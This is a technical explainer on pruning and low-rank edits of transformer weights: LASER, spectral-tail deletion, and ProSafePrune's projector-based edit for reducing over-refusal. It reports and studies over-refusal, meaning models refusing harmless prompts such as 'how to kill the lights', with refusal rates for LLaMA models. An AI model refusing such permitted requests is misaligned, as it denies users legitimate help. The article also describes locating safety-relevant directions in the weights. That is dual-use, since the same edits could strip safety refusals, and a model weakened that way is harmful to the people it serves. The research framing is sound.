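# Pruning Transformer Weights to Change Model Behaviour: Which Layers, Which Matrices, and at What Cost

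## What a transformer layer computes and what it means to prune it

Pruning removes parts of a neural network after training. Engineers developed it to make networks smaller and cheaper to run, ideally without changing their behaviour. Researchers now also use it to change what a large language model does without retraining it. They look for a few directions in the model's weight matrices that contribute to an unwanted behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests, and subtract them. Whether this works depends on which matrices they change and what else the subtracted directions contributed to.

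### One token through one layer

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all of a transformer's weights are in a stack of layers with the same structure. LLaMA-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, is a convenient example because much of the evidence on behavioural pruning comes from it. According to *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Savine, 2025), it has 32 layers, each with seven large weight matrices, or submodules. The query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O) matrices form the attention sublayer, and the up, gate and down matrices form the multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer that follows. Larger open models have more layers of the same kind. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026)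 lists six with between 40 and 88 layers.

The model first replaces each token with a vector of 4,096 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all previous sublayers. Models in this family normalise the input of every sublayer (*LLaMA*, 2023), so each sublayer works on a rescaled copy of the stream, written $h_i$ for token $i$.

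Attention moves information from one token to another. The Q, K and V matrices each multiply $h_i$, which gives a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The model cuts these vectors into 32 heads of 128 numbers each. Within a head it takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one, divides by $\sqrt{128}$, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then averages the value vectors with these weights, and the head's share of the O matrix maps the average back to 4,096 numbers:

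$$\text{head output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V h_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{128}}\right)$$

The model adds the outputs of all heads to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula contains two separable operations. Q and K determine how much each earlier token contributes, while V and O determine what content it contributes and where in the stream that content goes. If a user types "how to kill the lights", Q and K determine how heavily a head at the last token weights "kill", and V and O determine what information about "kill" reaches that token. Editing Q or K therefore affects a different part of the computation than editing V or O.

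The MLP works on each token separately. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, give the form that most current models use, SwiGLU, which with column vectors reads

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big[(W_{\text{up}}h) \odot \operatorname{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\big].$$

The up and gate matrices each expand the 4,096 numbers to 11,008. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero, and $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. A gate value near zero switches off the corresponding up value. Each of the 11,008 products is a neuron. The down matrix has one column per neuron, and the output of the MLP is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's value. The design goes back to *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen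 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that adopted it.

Each attention matrix in LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million, and each MLP matrix has about 45.1 million. A layer therefore has about 202 million weights, two thirds of them in the MLP.

Because both sublayers add their outputs to the stream, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) can express the model's final scores for the next token as a sum, with a term for each attention head, each MLP and the original token vector. Removing a head deletes its term and indirectly changes the term of every later sublayer, which now computes from a different stream. Elhage and colleagues note that information in the stream persists unless a later sublayer cancels it, so an edit in the middle of the stack can affect computation many layers later.

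### Rank, singular values and projectors

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector, and it usually stretches some directions more than others. The singular value decomposition (SVD) separates those directions. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) as it was. Its SVD has one piece for each of these directions:

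$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = 3\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The multipliers 3 and 1 are the singular values. Each piece has rank one, so all its outputs lie along a single line. The rank of the whole matrix is the number of pieces with a singular value above zero, here two. In this symmetric example, each piece has the same input and output direction. In general they differ, and the decomposition is $W=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, with input directions $v_i$, output directions $u_i$ and singular values $\sigma_i$. Geometrically, the matrix turns its input, stretches it along perpendicular axes and turns it again, and either turn may include a reflection. MathWorks' *Professor SVD* shows this for a matrix with stretches of 2 and 1/2, which maps a circle to an ellipse.

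If we drop the smaller piece of $W$, every entry of the remaining matrix is 1.5. The input (1, 0) now gives (1.5, 1.5) instead of (2, 1). No other rank-one matrix is closer to $W$, because keeping the largest pieces of an SVD always gives the best approximation of a given rank (the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem).

The singular values also measure how much of a matrix each piece accounts for. The squared entries of $W$ add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, and so do the squared singular values, 9 + 1. The larger piece accounts for 90 percent of that total. Dividing the total by the largest squared singular value gives the stable rank, 10/9 or about 1.1. A stable rank near one means that a single piece dominates, which the ordinary rank of two doesn't show because it counts both pieces equally.

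To remove a chosen direction we need a projector, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying in a given subspace and discards the rest. For the direction of (1, 1), scaled to length one and called $u$, the projector is

$$\Pi = uu^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The projector $\Pi$ sends (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), and applying it again changes nothing. The complement $I-\Pi$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, returns the discarded part, (0.5, −0.5). To project onto several perpendicular directions, we make them the columns of a matrix $U$, and the projector becomes $UU^\top$. Replacing $W$ with $(I-\Pi)W$ removes the part of its output along the chosen directions, whatever the input.

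Those directions need not come from the SVD of $W$. We could equally remove the first coordinate axis, which leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank again falls to one, but this edit removes part of both singular pieces and half of the squared size. Two families of methods differ in how they choose what to remove. One ranks the pieces of a weight matrix by singular value and removes some of them. The other derives directions from the model's internal responses to sample prompts and removes those, regardless of their size.

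### Four operations that share a name

The oldest form of pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually those with the smallest absolute values. In the example above, zeroing the two 1s removes half of the weights but leaves the 2s on the diagonal, so the rank is still two. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) cites work in which networks lost well over 90 percent of their weights without a significant drop in performance.

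Pruning can also remove whole neurons or attention heads. Removing a neuron means deleting its row from the up and gate matrices and its column from the down matrix. Removing a head from LLaMA-2-7B means deleting 128 rows from each of Q, K and V and 128 columns from O. This shrinks the matrices, so the model runs faster on ordinary hardware, whereas setting scattered weights to zero may not speed it up.

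Component pruning removes low-rank components from a weight matrix without changing the matrix's shape. Typically, every entry changes a little and none becomes zero. Small edits save no memory. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of full rank that loses 16 directions still has rank 4,080, and storing it as two thin factors saves memory only below rank 2,048. The advantage of the method is that it can remove any direction, whereas removing a neuron removes a coordinate axis from the outputs of the up and gate matrices. Those axes may be meaningful units, since Ferrando and colleagues explain that a function applied entry by entry, as in the MLP, encourages the model's features to line up with single neurons. The residual stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. A behaviour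 that occupies one direction in the stream may therefore be spread over thousands of coordinates, and deleting single coordinates would not isolate it.

Block deletion removes an entire layer or one of its two sublayers. This is possible because the residual stream carries the vector unchanged to the next sublayer. Deleting one layer of LLaMA-2-7B removes the layer's seven matrices, about 3 percent of the model's weights.

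"Pruning a whole layer" can mean either of the last two operations, which are very different. *ProSafePrune* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that edits middle layers so that models refuse fewer harmless requests. It uses "pruning the entire layer" to mean removing components from all of a layer's matrices while leaving every matrix in place. A reader from model compression would take the same words to mean that the whole layer is removed. The meaning of "layer" also varies. Elhage and colleagues use it for a single sublayer and call a pair of sublayers a "residual block", while Sharma and colleagues call the pair a "Transformer block".

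From here on, a layer is one attention sublayer followed by one MLP sublayer. *Whole-layer pruning* means applying component pruning to every submodule of a layer while keeping the layer in the model. *Block deletion* means removing an entire layer or sublayer.

### Over-refusal and how to measure it

When people prune a model to make it smaller, they judge the result by how little the outputs change for a given saving. Liu and colleagues still present pruning as a way to reduce memory use or computation. Pruning to change a model's behaviour has to change one behaviour and leave the others alone, so judging it takes at least two measurements, one of the target behaviour and one of the others.

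Over-refusal is the behaviour with the most detailed worked example. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but many models also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that declines to explain how to kill the lights in a room because of the word "kill". A harmless request that contains alarming words like this is called a pseudo-harmful prompt. On their account, safety training ties risky words to refusal too strongly, and the model neglects the context that makes the words innocent. They also cite earlier work which found that models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) tend to refuse harmless prompts more often. If the two tendencies depend on some of the same parts of the model, an edit that weakens one may well weaken the other.

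The *compliance rate* is the share of pseudo-harmful prompts that the model answers, and the *safety score* is the share of harmful prompts that it refuses. On PHTest, a collection of pseudo-harmful prompts, Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-7B wrongly refused 38.5 percent and the newer LLaMA-3-8B 10.5 percent, which correspond to compliance rates of 61.5 and 89.5 percent. They used WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals and harmful content, to judge the responses, so its errors affect both scores. A high compliance rate alone also doesn't show that the answers are good.

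Neither score means much alone, since a model that answers everything has perfect compliance and a model that refuses everything has perfect safety. Chen and colleagues also report the average of the two scores, called the tradeoff score. Both of these models would score 50 on it, as would one that refused at random, so the scale in effect starts at 50. The average also weights safety and compliance equally. A developer who fears harmful answers more than needless refusals would have reason to weight the two differently, and needs to see the scores separately.

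## Removing components by size: what large and small singular values carry

The simplest way to decide what to remove from a weight matrix is to rank its components by singular value and drop the smallest. Engineers had used this to compress models, usually cutting every matrix equally and accepting some loss of accuracy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported that applying the same cut to a single well-chosen matrix could make a model more accurate without retraining, which to their knowledge nobody had shown before. They called the method layer-selective rank reduction (LASER).

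### The LASER search

A LASER edit requires choosing a layer, a type of matrix within it, and the fraction $\rho$ of the matrix's maximum rank to keep. The edit keeps the largest pieces up to that rank and drops the rest. At $\rho = 0.01$, a matrix of rank 4,096 keeps 40 pieces. In the talk *Improving Reasoning in Language Models with LASER*, Misra, one of the method's developers, lists a smaller memory footprint among its advantages. An MLP matrix of LLaMA-2-7B cut to 40 pieces needs about 1.3 percent of its original space, but it is only one of 224 matrices, so a single edit shrinks the model by less than 1 percent.

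The method gives no way to predict which edit will help, so Sharma and colleagues searched for one. For their main results, they tried the input and output matrices of the MLP in every layer, with fractions from 0.9 down to 0.01, which makes more than 400 candidates for a 32-layer model. They picked the edit with the highest accuracy on 20 percent of each dataset and measured its effect on the other 80 percent. The table shows percent accuracy for GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) and LLaMA-2-7B. Layer numbers start at 0.

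| Task | GPT-J, before → after | Layer | LLaMA-2-7B, before → after | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts about people and places) | 13.1 → 24.0 | 27 | 35.6 → 37.6 | 28 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 19.6 → 19.5 | 27 | 16.5 → 17.2 | 27 |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.2 → 56.2 | 24 | 59.3 → 64.5 | 30 |
| Bias in Bios, gender | 70.9 → 97.5 | 14 | 75.5 → 88.4 | 24 |
| Bias in Bios, profession | 75.6 → 82.1 | 18 | 85.0 → 86.7 | 30 |
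| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 54.9 → 55.6 | 7 | 50.5 → 56.2 | 30 |
| Epistemic reasoning (who knows what) | 37.1 → 38.3 | 26 | 44.8 → 63.4 | 28 |
| WikidataQA (sentence completion) | 51.8 → 65.9 | 27 | 59.5 → 62.0 | 27 |

RoBERTa, an older 12-layer model that fills in masked words, gained between 0 and 8 points on the same tasks.

The largest gain in the table, on predicting a person's gender from a short biography, is useful for classification but isn't evidence that the edited model would write better answers. The prompt ends with "The person is", and Sharma and colleagues counted GPT-J as correct if it gave the right word, "male" or "female", more probability than the other. They also measured the log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right word. It rose from 3.86 to 4.20, so the typical probability of the right word fell from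 about 2.1 percent to 1.5 percent. GPT-J mostly favored other words both before and after the edit, so the large gain came from better ranking of two unlikely words.

### Why late MLP matrices

Before the wider search, Sharma and colleagues tried every type of matrix in GPT-J on CounterFact, a set of factual questions such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. Removing most of the components of the attention matrices had little effect. Removing components from the MLP matrices made the model worse in early layers but better from about layer 20 onwards, most clearly for the input matrix. Misra explains that the team had expected the loss to rise as they discarded more of a trained matrix, but in the late MLPs it fell.

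The wider search excluded the attention matrices because of this result, so the preference for MLP matrices over attention matrices comes mainly from one model and one dataset. The preference for late layers has broader support. All eight of the best edits to LLaMA-2-7B were in layers 24 to 30, and five of the eight for GPT-J were in its last seven layers. RoBERTa is a clear exception, with five of the eight in its first four layers. It reads text in both directions and has a different training task, so the late-layer pattern may be specific to models that predict the next word.

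It is also unclear how much the gains depend on singular values. Accuracy on CounterFact kept improving as Sharma and colleagues removed more components, and dropped only when 99.95 percent were gone. They found that removing the whole matrix could still be better than leaving it intact, though worse than keeping its few largest components. Zeroing the smallest individual weights in GPT-J's late MLPs gave a similar improvement. If deleting the whole matrix or zeroing individual weights gives much of the benefit, then at least part of it comes from weakening a late MLP, regardless of the method.

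### Which answers changed

GPT-J was trained on the Pile, a public text collection, so Sharma and colleagues could count the training examples that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each CounterFact question. The questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after the edit tended to be about rare facts. In their tests, deeper cuts added correct answers without losing any the model already had right, until accuracy began to fall. CounterFact has three wordings of each question, and among the questions that GPT-J answered correctly before the edit, the share it answered correctly in all three wordings rose by about 24.8 percentage points.

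They then combined edits, starting at the last layer and searching greedily for further MLP cuts that helped. The best single edit had raised accuracy on CounterFact from 13.1 to 24.0 percent, and the combination reached 29.2 percent. The size of this second gain is uncertain because the paper describes the 29.2 as top-10 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's ten most likely words, but compares it with a figure for the single most likely word. Perplexity on the Pile, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, also rose slightly, from 4.8 to 5.0, when they cut an MLP input matrix.

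To find out what the discarded components contributed, Sharma and colleagues reversed LASER and rebuilt the matrix from only its small components. On questions that the original model got wrong and the LASER-edited model got right, the original had often answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". With only the small components, GPT-J answered these questions with either a common word or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language. They suggested that the matrix holds several conflicting answers and that the conflict produces a generic word. In this view, LASER removes noise, but they left open why the noise would collect in the small components, and why in late MLPs.

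### Generic words and the Madrid example

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) offers a more specific explanation. A model can predict the next word from the last word alone (a distributional association), since "the" often follows "in" or "to". It can also combine several words from further back (in-context reasoning). Chen, Bruna and Bietti argue that MLPs tend to learn distributional associations and attention tends to learn in-context reasoning. On this account, truncating an MLP weakens the generic prediction, so the answer that depends on the context can become the top prediction.

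Their example is the prompt "Madrid is located in", which they gave to Pythia-1B, a small open model, before and after a LASER edit to its MLP weights. These are the probabilities of the next word:

| | the | Spain | a | southern | northern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.499 | 0.079 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| After LASER | 0.027 | 0.300 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.046 |

The model turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, so the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their scores. Before the edit, "the" scored $\ln(0.499/0.079) \approx 1.84$ higher than "Spain". Afterwards, "Spain" scored $\ln(0.300/0.027) \approx 2.41$ higher than "the", so the edit moved the difference by about 4.25. The new ranking makes the edit look more precise than it was. "The" and "a" together lost 0.539 of probability, but "Spain" gained only 0.221, and about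 half of what they lost went to words outside the table.

"Spain" was already the second most likely word, so the edit didn't add any knowledge. The original model continued the sentence with "the north of Spain", while the edited model continued it with "Spain". Chen, Bruna and Bietti note that the original model also predicts "Spain" directly if the prompt is "Madrid is located in the country of". In this case, a longer prompt can therefore have the same effect as the edit.

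The example also affects how to interpret LASER's results. Sharma and colleagues let GPT-J produce a single token on CounterFact, so an answer that began with "the" counted as wrong regardless of what would have followed. They let LLaMA-2-7B produce up to ten tokens, and it gained only 2.0 points on the same dataset, compared with 10.9 for GPT-J. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that the token limit caused the gap. On WikidataQA, both models could produce ten tokens and GPT-J still gained 14.1 points, so early generic words can't explain all of LASER's gains.

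Chen, Bruna and Bietti tested the explanation by training a two-layer transformer on artificial sequences, where they knew the right answer. A trigger token appeared several times in each sequence, followed by either an answer token, which differed from sequence to sequence, or a noise token, which was always the same. In their main experiment, the two were equally likely. The sequence ended with the trigger, and the model had to predict what came next. It had to look back through the sequence to predict the answer, but needed only the last token to predict the noise.

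The trained model predicted the noise token about half the time, as expected from its training data. With the second layer's MLP removed, it predicted the correct answer with a probability of about 0.98. The attention sublayer had learned to focus on the places where the answer followed the trigger and to ignore the noise.

They could also explain part of this mathematically, in a simpler model with one attention sublayer and one linear layer in place of the MLP. At the start of training, the linear layer works on the last token, which is always the trigger, so every example that ends in noise pushes it in the same direction. Attention still averages over the whole sequence and gets a much weaker signal. After one training step the preference for the noise token is approximately

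$$\eta_f\,\alpha \ \text{ from the linear layer,} \qquad \frac{\eta_v\,\alpha}{N} \ \text{ from attention,}$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability of noise, $N$ the number of ordinary tokens in the vocabulary, and $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ are the learning rates. With a large vocabulary the linear layer learns the association long before attention does. Attention then has more to gain from learning the answer.

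The order of learning was similar in Pythia-1B. The model began to predict "the" with high probability after about 10 training steps. It took about 2,000 steps before it could complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. At step 14,000, LASER raised the ratio of the right name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3 over 100 such sentences.

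This is good evidence that MLPs can hold generic associations that compete with better answers. It is weaker evidence about small singular values, because the clean result in the two-layer model came from removing the entire MLP. Chen, Bruna and Bietti link the noise to small singular values only for models without MLPs, where the value matrix has to store both kinds of information. For a simplified version with two input tokens, they proved that the trained matrix stores the noise in its smaller component. The full matrix still predicts noise with probability $\alpha$, while its larger component alone predicts the right answer with probability approaching one. Nobody has shown that training separates noise from right answers in the same way in the MLP matrices of large models.

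Chen, Bruna and Bietti count "Madrid is located in" as reasoning from context because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in". But the prompt doesn't contain "Spain", so the model must have stored the answer in its weights. They acknowledge that this could also be called an association. The edit favours an association with several words over an association with the last word, which is a narrower claim than saying it improves reasoning.

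Their results on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, support the narrower claim. They varied the number of worked examples in the prompt:

| Accuracy on GSM8K, percent | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, original → LASER | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original → LASER | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |

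LASER helped when the prompt contained one or two examples and hurt when it contained four or eight. An instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. For Phi-3, adding a second example to the prompt raised accuracy by 16.2 points, while LASER raised it by 10.1. LASER may therefore help by steering the model towards a useful kind of answer, which good examples can do without removing any components.

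### Deleting the largest directions

LASER keeps the largest components of a matrix, whereas *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Shihab, Akhter and colleagues, 2026) deletes them. The "tail" is the largest 1 percent of singular values. In an attention head with 128 usable directions, this means two directions each from Q and K. In the edited layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest 1 percent accounted for 37.6 percent of the total squared size. The smallest 1 percent accounted for less than a tenth of a percent in all four of the paper's models.

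They chose the layers from the weights alone, before testing any behaviour, so that they could not pick layers for showing large damage. First, a layer's singular values had to fall off steeply. If the $k$-th largest is roughly proportional to $k^{-1/a}$, the fitted $a$ had to be below 2.5. At exactly 2.5, the tenth singular value would be about 40 percent of the first. Second, the ratio of squared size between the layer's largest and smallest directions had to be above the median for the model. The rule selected layers 16 to 24 of Llama-3.1-8B and similar middle-to-late ranges in Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-3-Mini.

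The main edit removed the directions with the largest singular values from Q and K in the selected layers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 25.1 points, from 57.8 to 32.7 percent. To check whether any change of this size would do the same, Shihab and colleagues subtracted random directions with the same singular values from the original matrices. This lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points. They repeated the comparison on four models and five reasoning benchmarks. Deleting the learned directions did more damage than the average of five random edits in all 20 cases, and the difference was statistically significant in 18.

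Some of their other controls strengthen the result. Shrinking the largest directions instead of deleting them lowered GSM8K accuracy gradually, to 53.9 percent at three quarters of their original strength, 46.8 percent at half and 38.6 percent at a quarter. Deleting them and then scaling up the rest of the matrix to restore its total size gave 31.9 percent, so a general loss of strength doesn't explain the fall.

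Shihab and colleagues also ran a control whose result is harder to explain. They replaced the largest directions with random directions of the same size. The resulting model averaged 50.9 percent over the five benchmarks, compared with 35.1 percent after plain deletion and 57.9 percent for the original. They take the remaining loss of 7.0 points as evidence that the learned directions matter. But it is puzzling that adding random directions would recover most of the lost performance, since both edited models lack the same learned directions. Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. For the same edit to Q and K, the loss on the MMLU-CoT benchmark is 13.8 points in one table and 26.9 points when calculated from the scores in another. The contrast with random edits is large and consistent enough to take seriously, but the exact size of the effects needs replication.

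On 400 paired examples, Shihab and colleagues found that the edit spread attention more evenly and reduced the share of attention on relevant tokens by 18 percentage points. The share of examples in which the model attached a value to the wrong person or quantity rose from 12 to 33 percent. We would expect this if the large directions in Q and K help the model find the right earlier token. They describe the link between attention and errors as a correlation because they didn't manipulate attention separately. Edits to V and O or to the MLP also did substantial damage, so large directions matter there too.

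### How far the two results conflict

At its most severe setting, LASER keeps only the largest 1 percent of a matrix's components, the part that Shihab and colleagues delete. Both results are compatible with the largest components contributing most to the model's performance. The two papers may conflict on the smallest components. LASER sometimes produced large gains by removing them, but when Shihab and colleagues deleted the smallest half, accuracy on GSM8K was 57.9 percent, practically the same as the original 57.8. Accuracy rose to 58.5 percent only when they also scaled up the remaining components by 3 percent, so they don't credit the gain to the deletion. The 0.7-point gain is also smaller than the variation between their runs.

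This isn't a direct failure to replicate LASER, because Sharma and colleagues also found little benefit in attention matrices, and their largest gains came from much deeper cuts to late MLPs. The tasks differ too, because GSM8K requires a chain of written steps while CounterFact needs one word. Chen, Bruna and Bietti ran the closest comparison. They truncated MLPs in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on GSM8K with eight worked examples, the same number Shihab and colleagues used, and found that LASER reduced accuracy by 2.2 points. On this benchmark, then, neither group found a benefit from removing small components under the standard prompt. This evidence conflicts with the broad reading of LASER, in which small singular values are noise and deleting them improves reasoning in general.

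### What size can and cannot tell

A piece's contribution to the output depends on the input as well as on its singular value. For an input $h$, piece $i$ contributes $\sigma_i (v_i^\top h)\,u_i$, so a small piece matters if the input lies mostly along $v_i$. The example matrix in the previous section had pieces of size 3 and 1. For the input (2, −1), the larger piece contributes (1.5, 1.5) and the smaller one (1.5, −1.5), which are equally long. For the input (1, −1), the larger piece contributes nothing, and the smaller one produces the whole output.

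Singular values also describe one matrix at a time, but matrices work together. An attention score depends on the product of Q and K and, in the models that Shihab and colleagues studied, on a rotation of the queries and keys according to their position in the text. A large direction in Q matters little if K has almost nothing to match it. When the researchers chose the edits to Q and K jointly, to remove the largest directions of the product, the average for Llama-3.1-8B fell to 32.4 percent, compared with 35.1 percent when they removed the largest directions of each matrix separately.

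Nor can we always treat a single piece as a unit with its own meaning. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two directions, applied to both inputs and outputs, gives an equally valid decomposition. If they are nearly equal, the directions are unique but very sensitive to small changes. Compare

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0\\0&0.99\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.01\\0.01&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

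The matrices $A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}$ and $B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ differ by only 0.01 in each entry, and both have the singular values 1.01 and 0.99. But the singular directions of $A$ are the coordinate axes, while those of $B$ are the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). If we drop the component with the smaller singular value from each, the two matrices become very different: $A$ maps the input (1, 0) to (1.01, 0), while $B$ maps it to (0.505, 0.505). The two directions span the same plane in both cases, so it makes sense to keep or remove the pair together. The same holds for larger groups of similar singular values. A cut through the middle of such a group, at 5 percent of the rank for instance, separates directions that the matrix scales by almost the same amount.

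The size of a singular value is still useful for estimating the risk of removing its component. Removing a component changes the output by at most its singular value times the length of the input, so very small components are usually safe to delete from a single matrix. Shihab and colleagues found that deleting the largest ones can be very harmful. But a singular value doesn't show whether a component contributes to a fact, a generic word or a refusal. Sharma and colleagues had to test hundreds of edits against labelled answers to find the helpful ones, and the best layer and fraction of components to remove varied by task.

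## Removing components by the behaviour they serve

We can choose which components to remove by running the model on prompts that produce the unwanted behaviour and looking for associated directions in its activations, rather than by ranking components by size. ProSafePrune (Chen et al.) uses this approach to reduce over-refusal. It records each weight matrix's outputs for harmless, harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts, then weakens the directions that the harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts share but the harmless ones lack.

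### Editing a matrix and filtering its output

Suppose we already know which directions to remove and have built the projector $P$ onto them. We could let the submodule compute $Wh$ as usual and filter the result every time the model runs. Or we could replace $W$ once with $W' = (I-P)W$. The output is the same for every input, because it doesn't matter which of the two multiplications we carry out first:

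$$W'h = \big[(I-P)W\big]h = (I-P)\big(Wh\big).$$

The example matrix from the first section, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), maps the input (1, 0) to (2, 1). Filtering out the direction of (1, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5). The edited matrix is

$$(I-P)W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which maps (1, 0) directly to (0.5, −0.5). If a submodule also adds a constant vector to its output, we have to filter that vector as well.

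The same identity applies to the residual stream. The stream is the sum of the initial token vectors and the outputs of every O and down matrix, so filtering it everywhere is equivalent to filtering each of those terms. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) remove a single direction from the stream to reduce over-refusal, and they point out that writing this edit into the weights beforehand adds no memory use or running time.

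Chen and colleagues took 16 minutes to generate answers to 200 prompts with ProSafePrune and 21 minutes with the single-direction method. However, they ran the single-direction method as a filter that interrupts the model's computation. If they had written the direction into the weights instead, that model should have run as fast as the one pruned with ProSafePrune.

The side on which we multiply also matters. Multiplying from the left, as above, filters the output. Multiplying from the right, $W(I-P)$, makes the matrix ignore part of its input. If $P$ is the projector onto the first coordinate axis, the two edits give

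$$(I-P)W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W(I-P)=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input (1, 0), the first matrix outputs (0, 1) and the second outputs zero. A matrix's column space is the set of its possible outputs, while its row space contains the input directions it responds to. Chen and colleagues find their directions in the outputs and multiply $W$ from the left, so they remove directions from the column space, although they describe the edit as removing components from the row space. Their wording may come from the fact that left multiplication recombines the rows of $W$.

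### Finding directions in the outputs

The method for obtaining the projector comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, who wanted to find out which parts of a model's weights its safety behaviour depends on. An ordinary SVD finds the low-rank matrix closest to $W$. Their variant, ActSVD, finds the low-rank matrix whose *outputs* are closest to those of $W$ on a chosen set of prompts. If the columns of $X$ are the inputs that reach the matrix when the model processes these prompts, the task is to find

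$$\widehat W = \underset{\operatorname{rank}\widehat W\le r}{\arg\min}\ \lVert WX-\widehat WX\rVert_F^2,$$

where the double bars with subscript $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The solution is to take the SVD of $WX$, put its first $r$ output directions into the columns of $U$, and set $\widehat W = UU^\top W$. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no matrix of rank $r$ is closer to $WX$ than $UU^\top WX$, and this is exactly what $UU^\top W$ produces from the inputs $X$.

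ActSVD's result can differ greatly from the SVD of the weights because ActSVD takes the inputs into account. A component with a small singular value can still dominate the output if the inputs lie mostly along its input direction.

A large direction in the outputs for harmful prompts may encode something unrelated to harm, such as grammar or the fact that the text is an instruction. The SVD finds the subspace that best approximates a single set of outputs. This doesn't make Chen and colleagues' subspaces the best at telling the three kinds of prompt apart, as they suggest it does. Isolating a behaviour requires comparing several sets. Wei and colleagues compared two, with one projector built from general instructions and another from refusals of harmful requests. The product $(I-\Pi^{\text{general}})\,\Pi^{\text{safety}}\,W$ is the part of the matrix that contributes to the refusals along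 directions that the general instructions don't use. ProSafePrune extends this product to three sets of prompts. *LSSF* (2026), another method built on ActSVD, standardises the outputs before the decomposition so that coordinates with large values don't dominate it.

### The ProSafePrune edit

Chen and colleagues use 200 harmless prompts from Alpaca-Cleaned (a collection of everyday instructions), 200 harmful prompts from HEx-PHI and 200 pseudo-harmful prompts from OR-Bench. Some OR-Bench prompts are obviously harmless and others are nearly harmful, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how harmful each one seemed and kept those with mid-range ratings.

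They run all 600 prompts through the model and record the output of each submodule. They average this output over the tokens of a prompt, which gives one vector per prompt and a matrix of 200 columns for each kind. From each of the three matrices they keep the first 16 singular directions and build a projector: $\Pi_s$ for the safe prompts, $\Pi_u$ for the harmful (unsafe) ones and $\Pi_p$ for the pseudo-harmful ones. The edit is

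$$\Omega = (I-\Pi_s)\,\Pi_u\,\Pi_p, \qquad W' = (I-\lambda\Omega)\,W.$$

The factors of $\Omega$ act from right to left. First, $\Pi_p$ keeps the part of an output that lies in the pseudo-harmful subspace. Then $\Pi_u$ keeps only what also lies along harmful directions. According to Chen and colleagues, this part causes over-refusal because later layers treat it as a sign of harm. Finally, $I-\Pi_s$ removes anything along directions that also appear in outputs for harmless prompts. The edit subtracts $\lambda$ times the remainder from the original output, where the strength $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1.

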